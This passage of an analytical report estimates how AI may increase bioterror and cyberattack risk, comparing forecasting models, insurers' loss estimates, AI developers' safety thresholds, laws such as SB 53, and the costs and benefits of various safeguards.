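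Most people also have no intuitive sense of the difference between odds of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Righetti gave his reviewers a list of familiar odds to compare, such as the one-in-140 chance that a random person is a millionaire. This may help people express a belief consistently, but it cannot replace the missing evidence. In the first survey about the Active Site trial, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The median was 0.3%, but the estimates of those two groups differed by a factor of at least 200.

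People who estimate the stages of a model one by one may also forget that those who pass the early stages are unusually able, which makes the product of their estimates too low. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and asked them for an overall estimate, which could differ from the product, and several adjusted the result.

The objection that willingness changes is harder to answer. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and publicity about one attack can inspire others. The public record is also incomplete. For one toxin, it contains about one American incident every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. He allowed for unrecorded attempts when he chose his rates, but his range for biologists extends only tenfold above the central estimate, so a thirtyfold undercount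 could still put the true rate above that range. Governments may have private records that would narrow the range.

Experts have also used similar models to reach opposite conclusions, for example about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents. The best argument for the calculation is that it shows people where they disagree, even if its result only reflects what the modeller already believed. For example, four of the reviewers thought that a technical education makes people less likely to become violent extremists, while two thought it makes them more likely. Righetti published an interactive version of the model in which readers can enter their own numbers and see how much such a disagreement changes the result.

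A developer's decision about whether to release an AI model implies a view of the risk, even if the developer refuses to forecast it. For this decision, the proportional increases may be more useful than the absolute probabilities. In the surveys and Righetti's model, the median chance of an epidemic rises by a factor of about two to nine, depending on what AI is assumed to do. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti used answers from the 2025 survey to estimate several parts of his model, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters who reviewed it.

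## Models of AI-enabled cyber losses

Modellers of cyberattacks can start from records of real losses, which Righetti could not do for epidemics. Two published models estimate how much AI adds to those losses. Insurers also have their own models, because they must set prices before they know a year's claims.

### Nine scenarios based on test scores

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by a team from the nonprofit SaferAI and other organisations, covers nine kinds of attack. For each, the team estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from a successful attack. The starting values come from incident data and case studies, mostly from before attackers used AI widely.

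Estimators then judged how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular test problem. The problems come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 flaws in real software. The team compared the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, with a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in both.

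Nine security specialists made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the roles of five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. A simulation drew repeatedly from the estimated ranges to produce a yearly loss for each scenario. The table shows the direction of change with the best AI of October 2025.

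| Attack | Attacker's skill (1–5) | Chance of success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing** | 1 | Up | Up |
| **Data theft with bought passwords** | 2 | Not up | Up |
| **Stealing passwords for sale** | 2 | Up | Up |
| **Flooding a service with traffic** | 3 | Up | Up |
| **Ransomware, small company** | 3 | Up | Up |
| **Ransomware, large company** | 3 | Up | Down |
| **Sabotage, small infrastructure site** | 4 | Up | Up |
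| **Sabotage, large infrastructure site** | 4 | Up | Up |
| **State espionage** | 5 | Down | Down |

The number of attacks rose most for phishing and data theft with bought passwords, both of which need little skill. But expected harm did not consistently rise more for unskilled attackers than for skilled ones. Expected harm was higher still with the hypothetical stronger AI. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the best models solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026, so the 2025 results probably understate what current models would add.

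### Why espionage appears to fall

The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of 2025 could mislead the most capable spies or slow them down, though they accepted that a top state team could limit the problem. It would still be odd if access to AI made these spies attack less often.

The other cause is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the SaferAI model calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. Suppose the baseline for a group is most likely 10 attacks a year, with a range of 5 to 100. The average is about 24. If an estimator then says that with AI the most likely number is still 10 but the range is 5 to 15, the average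 drops to 10. The modelled fall in espionage is therefore poor evidence that AI would reduce it.

The simulated experts were also more cautious than the human specialists. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower. They are therefore least reliable on the quantities needed to tell whether attacks become more frequent or more severe. The model multiplies these quantities, so the gaps compound, and the human specialists sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

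### Which factor adds the most risk

Across the nine scenarios, the factor that adds the most risk in one often matters little in another, or even falls. Because the four factors multiply, the team divided each change in risk among them by comparing logarithms. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the extra attackers would account for about two-thirds of the increase.

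The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit it. Anthropic's misuse cases suggest otherwise, since they include single attackers who each targeted dozens of organisations.

The model gives mixed evidence on whether attackers would move to bigger victims. The number of ransomware attackers targeting small companies rose, but the number targeting large ones barely did. The number of attackers targeting infrastructure rose faster for large sites than for small ones, especially with the stronger AI, yet successful attacks on large sites rose less.

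Harm per attack can rise in this model, but it represents catastrophes poorly. It uses a range around the average cost of an attack, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that people find it hard to include rare, extreme losses in such an average and recommends modelling them separately. None of the nine scenarios involves an attacker who breaks into one software supplier to reach thousands of its customers, which is how NotPetya spread. The team regards its numbers as illustrative and advises against basing decisions on them.

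### A baseline of $500 billion a year

Estimates of total cyber damage vary widely. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024 reporting losses of $16.6 billion, but many victims never complain and most live outside the United States. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, and added evidence from security spending. Their estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. It also counts defence spending as harm, so the total could rise in a year when attacks did less damage but companies bought more protection.

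The modellers divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack at five levels of skill. They then estimated what would happen if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm AI adds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing and simple malware** | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 22% |
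| **Business fraud and ransomware against small firms** | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 17% |
| **Ransomware and data theft at large companies** | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 12% |
| **Attacks on well-protected organisations and suppliers** | $60 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.4% |
| **Infrastructure and national-scale attacks** | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.03% |
| **Total** | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 14% |

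In the model, AI can change the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success, but not the loss from a given type of attack, so the model cannot show that AI makes any type more harmful. The average loss across all types can still change with the mix of attacks. It falls from about $48,000 to $44,000 as successful attacks rise by about 23%, because most of the added attacks are of types that cause smaller losses. These results follow from values the modellers chose, so they are not independent evidence that AI mainly adds limited attacks.

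The paper uses a number, success rate and cost for each type of attack that were chosen to make the total $500 billion, and it describes its values for AI's effect as illustrative priors. The calculation would attribute about $50 billion of added harm even to an AI model that could never complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company. Nearly all of that harm would come from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks.

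The model also applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If the success rates of existing attackers at the three lower levels rose by as much, the total would be about $164 billion instead of $68 billion.

The assumptions about the top two levels hardly affect the total harm AI adds, but they greatly affect how often it adds a very large attack. The modellers assume that AI would draw less skilled people into attacks at these levels and that nearly all of them would fail. If these newcomers succeeded as often as the attackers already at these levels, the added harm would rise by only 5%, to about $71 billion. But AI would add an attack costing at least $3 billion about once every seven years, instead of once every 380.

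Either rate is small compared with the model's baseline of seven such attacks a year, but that baseline looks too high. It includes an average of 1.2 attacks a year that cost $10 billion each. NotPetya did about that much damage in 2017, and at the assumed rate there should have been about ten more attacks of that size since then. No other known attack has done nearly as much damage, though some espionage may have done damage that nobody has measured.

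### Separate breaches and shared failures

Insurers have to distinguish separate claims from accumulation, in which one event leads many customers to claim at once. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) notes that attacks have become complex operations that can hit several organisations simultaneously. Accidental outages can also affect several organisations at the same time.

Insurers face losses both from separate breaches and from flaws shared by many companies. As in the earlier example of 1,000 companies, the two can cost the same on average, but a shared flaw causes the whole loss in a single year.

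Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies and every breach costs $1 million. There are 20 separate breaches in an average year, and once in 500 years an attacker exploits one flaw at all 1,000 companies.

| | Average yearly loss | Loss in the worst year in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | $22 million | About $33 million |
| **Twice as many separate breaches** | $42 million | About $58 million |
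| **A shared attack five times as likely** | $30 million | About $1 billion |

Doubling the separate breaches adds more to the average, but the insurer could cover most of the increase by raising premiums. The shared attack would bankrupt it unless it had far more capital than its usual claims require. If the shared attack became only twice as likely, occurring once in 250 years, the last column would barely change, because it would still be rarer than the worst year in 200. An insurer that looked only at that column would miss the added risk.

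Insurers pass much of this risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure them. In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, S&P Global expects reinsurers to remain the main absorbers of accumulated cyber losses. Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, estimated the insurance industry's 1-in-200-year cyber loss at $46 billion, 38% more than a year earlier, according to Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn*. That is almost three times the $16.4 billion in cyber premiums that the reinsurer Swiss Re expects insurers to collect worldwide in 2026.

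Such estimates are rough. In an earlier Guy Carpenter study comparing several catastrophe models, estimates of the 200-year loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, Insurance Day reported. Estimates of the 50-year loss ranged from $5.5 billion to $23.4 billion. Even if AI had doubled the chance of a shared failure, the resulting change in estimated losses could be smaller than the differences between models.

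### What insurers expect

Most insurers and modellers who have written about AI expect it to affect ordinary claims, accumulated losses or both, but few have estimated by how much. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026), one of the less alarming assessments, finds that AI seems mainly to amplify existing risks rather than create new kinds of loss, and that AI-related claims remain limited.

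Those claims are an incomplete measure. Swiss Re estimates that only 5–10% of the smallest businesses have cyber insurance, compared with 60–70% of large companies. Even so, The Star's *Munich Re* (2026) reports that most incidents and claims affect small firms. If AI mainly adds cheap attacks on small businesses, most will not appear in insurers' figures.

Insurers know more about large companies' losses, although a policy pays only up to a limit. Large American companies buy about $120 million of cover on average, and in the past five years about ten losses a year would have exceeded that amount. Swiss Re suggests that some companies may need to double their cover, partly because greater use of AI could make them more dependent on digital systems.

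Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the average cyber claim from Chubb's American clients with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled between 2024 and 2025, to about $4.4 million per incident, while the average for small firms was stable. Chubb cites the rising cost of interrupted business and of lawsuits over stolen data, so the increase is not evidence that AI made attacks more destructive.

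In *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), CyberCube, which builds risk models for insurers, estimates a 25% chance that the loss ratio will end the year at least 10 percentage points above plan. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. The estimated chance is 10% for 20 points above plan and in the low single digits for 30 points. Based on Swiss Re's premium forecast, 30 points would mean about $4.9 billion in claims above plan, a bad year but only about a tenth of Guy Carpenter's 200-year loss.

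These probabilities combine more frequent claims with costlier ones. They come from the model as it stood when Mythos appeared, so they do not measure what Mythos adds. CyberCube thinks the model's assumptions need review. It expects AI could cause a sudden rise in ordinary claims, a lasting increase in the risk of catastrophe, or both. As a precedent, it cites 2019, when ransomware services spread and American insurers' loss ratios rose by an average of 30 points. Insurers did not understand the scale of the rise until they saw the full year's accounts in early 2020.

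The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw* suggests that actuaries reconsider how often they expect both ordinary attacks and catastrophes, especially where many companies depend on one supplier, such as Amazon's cloud service. It puts insured cyber losses at $500 million in 2019 and $4–6 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 1% of the estimated $500 billion in total cyber damage.

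Others worry more about simultaneous losses. *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article in Insurance Journal, argues that AI finds and exploits flaws faster than companies can fix them, and warns of large events that strike many companies through the same weakness. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* adds that AI companies could themselves become shared points of failure if enough businesses depend on them. An attack on one could then interrupt thousands of businesses.

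Cyber insurance prices do not yet reflect much alarm. Swiss Re found that they fell by about 5% in 2026, the fourth yearly fall in a row. It attributes this to competition, as insurers are offering more cover than customers want to buy. The experience of 2019 also suggests that prices may not rise until after losses occur.

### How much AI helps defenders

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, detect intruders and write fixes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* leaves this out of its main estimate but tests how much it could matter. If better defences removed half the harm that AI adds at the two lowest levels of skill, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If they removed all of it, about $18 billion would remain, almost entirely from ransomware and data theft at large companies.

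The average loss per added attack would then rise from about $29,000 to $4 million, because only expensive attacks would be left. Insurers would see fewer but larger claims, even though AI-assisted defence would have made everyone safer.

The modellers offer no measurement to support their view that defensive AI is most advanced against these simpler attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* leaves out defensive AI because attackers will probably adopt new tools faster than defenders.

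Defence against shared failures depends largely on timing. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, and attackers take 25 days to learn how to exploit the flaw, so the company is exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the exposure rises to 25 days, and the company would have to install the fix within ten days to keep its exposure at five. AI can help a supplier write the fix sooner, but each customer may still have to test and install it.

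Finding the flaw before attackers do avoids much of this problem. In the project that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic concentrated on critical infrastructure and widely used software. Repairing one flaw in such software can protect thousands of companies, so this approach could reduce accumulated losses more than it reduces ordinary claims. CyberCube considers the approach responsible but fears that flaws elsewhere will remain and that defenders will not keep their lead for long. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites TitanCA, a project in which AI agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. That figure does not show how many organisations installed the fixes before criminals found the same flaws.

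Actual incidents provide some evidence. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) states that the number of cyber incidents stabilised in several countries in 2025, and credits AI-driven detection and greater resilience. But police action and better backups could also have kept the number down, and Chubb does not separate their effects from those of AI. In the same year, the average cost of an American data breach reached a record of more than $10.2 million. These figures predate much stronger models such as Mythos Preview and Astra.

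## What each view implies for safeguards

Faster software updates can help protect a small firm from ransomware, but preventing an epidemic takes different safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses. AI developers have already had to choose which attacks to guard against, because their safety policies set thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs extra protection. METR found such thresholds in 9 of the 12 published policies it compared, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

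### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. According to the company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical model could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development too.

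In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. It describes the danger as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by terrorists and other non-state attackers. Critical covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, which might kill millions. In cybersecurity, OpenAI likewise associates High with more attacks of existing kinds, and Critical with catastrophes such as a lone attacker breaking into military or industrial systems.

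Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes between non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. The first category covers novices making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the second covers weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon (*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*). Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet. A model that saved a moderately resourced team a year of work might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

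Of the three, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is the closest to the formula for expected harm. It applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. It is unclear whether "severe" describes each attack or the yearly total. Ten thousand extra attacks costing $1 million each would do as much damage as NotPetya, though the phrase "high-impact" suggests that Google DeepMind has larger attacks in mind. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level because of its capabilities without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on the resulting harm.

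| Threshold | What the model can do | Harm the developer has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI High, biology** | Help novices make known threats | More frequent attacks |
| **OpenAI Critical, biology** | Help an expert develop a new threat, or make a new or regulated one without human help | Millions of deaths |
| **OpenAI High, cyber** | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | A larger volume of existing attacks |
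| **OpenAI Critical, cyber** | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack, without human guidance | Catastrophe caused by a single actor |
| **Anthropic, non-novel weapons** | Help novices make known weapons | A catastrophe |
| **Anthropic, novel weapons** | Replace world-leading specialists | Far more damage than past catastrophes |
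| **Google DeepMind, cyber** | Give substantial help with high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. The company still tests its models' hacking abilities, and it limited access to Mythos Preview although no threshold required it to.

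OpenAI's levels may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems it was building. Searches have turned up no new version. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI was still using the old labels in November, when it gave a "Critical" rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, and released it only to vetted customers.

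### Why High does not mean limited

OpenAI's High and Critical levels both concern severe harm, so they don't separate limited attacks from catastrophes. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A known agent can also be contagious. In Righetti's laboratory and planning scenario, AI gives the kind of help the High level describes, and epidemics become seven times as likely but no deadlier.

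High is therefore closer to the access effect, which can make catastrophic attacks more likely without any new weapon. Critical is closer to the ceiling effect, but the match is imperfect because a model connected to laboratory equipment would be Critical if it could make a known, regulated agent without human help, even though the worst possible attack would be no worse than before.

The biological definitions of the two levels also leave a gap, because neither covers a model that helps experts make a known virus but is of little use to novices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of its three tiers for these weapons. Anyone who agrees with Lentzos that organisations with their own scientists are the more immediate danger would want a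 threshold for this case. The Active Site trial suggests that novices may be unable to use advice that an expert could, so a model could help experts without helping novices much.

The High level is also vague about how many novices a model must help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the text could mean 0.01% of them or all of them. Among the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's model, that would be either 2,000 people or all 20 million.

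### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to address catastrophic risks. Both set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. SB 53 counts the damage from a single incident, not a year's total. OpenAI uses a similar threshold in its governance framework, so it has two definitions of severe harm, one starting at about 50 deaths and the other at thousands.

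If AI mainly makes limited attacks more common, a definition based on single incidents leaves out most of the problem. In the earlier example, a tenfold rise in limited attacks kills 4,500 more people a year, but no attack kills more than five. LockBit's average victim paid about $200,000, so a single attack would have to do 5,000 times that much damage to reach $1 billion. California's law also excludes cyberattacks unless the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Several of the most serious breaches in Anthropic's reports might not qualify, however much they cost, because people directed every step.

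Someone more worried about rare, catastrophic attacks would welcome a focus on large incidents, but might object that the law treats 60 deaths and 60 million deaths alike. The law also does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be before a developer has to act, and that probability is the main uncertainty about epidemics.

Lawmakers could cover both concerns by adding a threshold for the yearly total of similar small attacks and a higher threshold for epidemics. The yearly threshold would be hard to enforce because investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

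### If limited attacks are the main problem

Many of the best defences against limited attacks depend little on what a model refuses to answer. Small-scale criminals mostly need ordinary things that honest users also ask for, such as a convincing email or a working program. A developer can learn more from patterns of use, such as one account trying stolen passwords at dozens of companies. It can then ban the user and warn the police and the intended victims.

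Potential victims also need help, especially small organisations with no security staff or insurance. Many of the American water systems attacked in July 2026 reportedly had default or weak passwords, which would have cost almost nothing to change. Software that updates itself protects such organisations better than advice they have no time to follow. Police can also make crime less profitable, as they did by disrupting the major ransomware gangs in 2024.

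In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch argues that monitoring can also limit the danger of large attacks. When people use a model through its developer's servers, small-scale misuse will probably be noticed before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. If so, the number of small attacks is a useful warning of larger ones.

This argument works better for computing than for biology. In Righetti's scenario where AI helps, people would make nearly 90 serious attempts for every virus released, so there could be many warnings. But a failed laboratory project may leave little for anyone to notice. Withdrawing the model also does not erase what a user has already learned or stop a virus that is spreading.

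### If rare catastrophes are the main problem

An AI developer who fears an epidemic can let its models help with most biology but refuse the few tasks that matter most for starting an epidemic. Scientists who need help with those tasks for legitimate work can apply for vetted access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a similar programme, begun in May 2026, for trusted developers of defences against biological attacks and pandemics.

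Vetting is better at keeping out novices than capable attackers, who may have real qualifications and a respectable employer. The five biological cases that Anthropic reported in September all involved working scientists, so a developer would have to check the project as well as the person.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA can also check what customers order. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead wanted governments to make this mandatory, because only some companies were screening their orders when he wrote. An attacker can order from any supplier that does not check. Unlike refusals, screening works whichever AI model the attacker used. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that mandatory screening and well-protected models together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But Halstead warns that a newly designed agent might not resemble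 anything on a screening list, so the current checks are better suited to the access effect than to the ceiling effect.

Biological design tools pose further problems for regulators. Halstead notes that many research groups in different countries make these tools cheaply and usually let anyone download them. Rules that apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power may not cover the most dangerous tools. Testing these tools is also riskier than testing chatbots, because the only sure way to test a new virus design is to make the virus. Halstead suggests that governments instead regularly review published research for signs of dangerous abilities.

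Vaccines, early detection and protective equipment reduce deaths once an epidemic has started. If AI made epidemics seven times as likely, as in the worked example, halving the deaths in each one would save an average of 8,750 lives a year. These preparations also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so they could be worth paying for even if AI added no risk.

### Measures that serve both aims

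The ratings in the table are judgements, because nobody has measured how well most of these safeguards work against AI-assisted attacks.

| Safeguard | Many limited attacks | Rare catastrophes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring how people use AI models** | Strong | Moderate | Misses models people run themselves |
| **Policing and help for small organisations** | Strong | Weak | There are very many possible victims |
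| **Repairing widely used software** | Strong | Strong (cyber) | Users have to install the repairs |
| **Backups and practice in restoring services** | Strong | Strong (cyber) | Cannot undo the theft of data |
| **Refusing a few dangerous biology requests** | Weak | Strong | Blocks some legitimate research |
| **Vetted access to the strongest models** | Moderate | Moderate to strong | Skilled attackers may pass |
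| **Screening DNA orders** | Weak | Strong for known agents | May miss new designs |
| **Vaccines and early detection** | Weak | Strong (biology) | Expensive and slow to build up |

Repairing shared software is the safeguard that most clearly helps with both problems, because the same flaw can let a criminal into one small firm or a state into thousands of companies. CNA reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That is about $1,300 per flaw, very little for software that runs many of the world's servers. But the flaws vary in seriousness, and the figure doesn't include the work of installing the repairs.

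OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have an advantage that may be brief. It urges governments to get advanced AI to defenders and deal with old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI gains from this advice because it sells tools that defenders would use. The advice is still sound on either view, because a utility that can restore its systems quickly loses less in both an ordinary ransomware attack and a nationwide one.

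### What restrictions cost

Filters inevitably block some harmless requests. Halstead accepts that it is difficult to reduce the misuse of biological tools without interfering somewhat with their benign uses. The number of harmless users blocked for each attacker depends on how rare attackers are. Righetti estimates that about one laboratory biologist in 3.3 million would try to start an epidemic in a given year. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of biologists, it would block about 33,000 innocent biologists for every would-be attacker.

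Even so, the filter might be worthwhile. In Righetti's model, AI raises such an attacker's chance of making a virus from 20% to 40%, which adds about 67,000 expected deaths per attacker. Denying attackers that help would prevent about two expected deaths for each biologist wrongly blocked. But if biologists are a tenth as likely to attack as he estimates, and an epidemic would kill 100,000 people instead of 2.5 million, the filter would prevent one expected death for every 125 biologists blocked. Delays to medical research might then cause more deaths than the filter prevented. The filter would also prevent fewer deaths if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

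Attackers can often avoid a developer's safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people already have. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accounts for this by multiplying the harm AI adds by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for vetted access, and potentially higher for open weights. Applying the same factor to small and large attacks may be wrong, because vetting could keep out nine-tenths of small-time fraudsters while barely slowing a state that can steal an account or build its own model.

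Access limits on the strongest models give defenders time. If an open-weight model matched a restricted model after a year, defenders would have had that year to repair software flaws that the restricted model could find. A year is less useful in biology, where vaccines and detection systems can take much longer to develop.

Restrictions can also hold defenders back. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say that limits on OpenAI's defender programme put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

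Competition could weaken restrictions further. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Such an adjustment may be reasonable for abilities that are already widespread, but several developers could each decide that their own contribution to the risk was small while the total grew.

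### Whether catastrophes should come first

The case for giving catastrophes priority can hold even if they are unlikely. If the yearly chance of an epidemic attack is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the average is about 0.5%, fifty times the lower figure, so weak evidence is a poor reason to plan only for the lower one. Societies can also improve their defences after the first few limited attacks, but the first successful epidemic attack could kill millions, so governments that waited for clear evidence from past attacks would act too late.

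Critics reply that this reasoning lets a large enough imagined death toll outweigh any number of real victims, however weak the grounds for its probability. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an AI doomsday was distracting from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and surveillance. A hospital that cannot afford to replace its old computers could make the same complaint.

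OpenAI partly answers this objection by tracking a risk only if it can describe a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm and can measure the abilities involved. These rules exclude purely imaginary disasters, but they do not establish how many people would attempt an attack, a number that accounts for much of the uncertainty in Righetti's model.

Some evidence suggests that attention to catastrophes does not displace concern about present harm. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, reading about existential risks from AI did not make participants less worried about its immediate harms. But governments and companies have limited budgets, so spending more on preventing catastrophes could still leave them less to spend on present harms.

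Many safeguards draw on different budgets. DNA suppliers can screen orders without taking money from the police, and an AI developer can refuse a few biology requests while still banning fraudsters. The conflict is greater when one organisation has to choose between them. Suppose AI has made limited attacks ten times as common and epidemic attacks seven times as likely, as in the worked example, and a government can afford only one programme. Preventing a tenth of the limited attacks would save 500 lives a year, and a programme against epidemic attacks would save as many by reducing their yearly chance by 3%. But if the yearly chance of an epidemic attack before AI was one in 100,000, even eliminating that risk entirely would now save only 175 lives a year on average.
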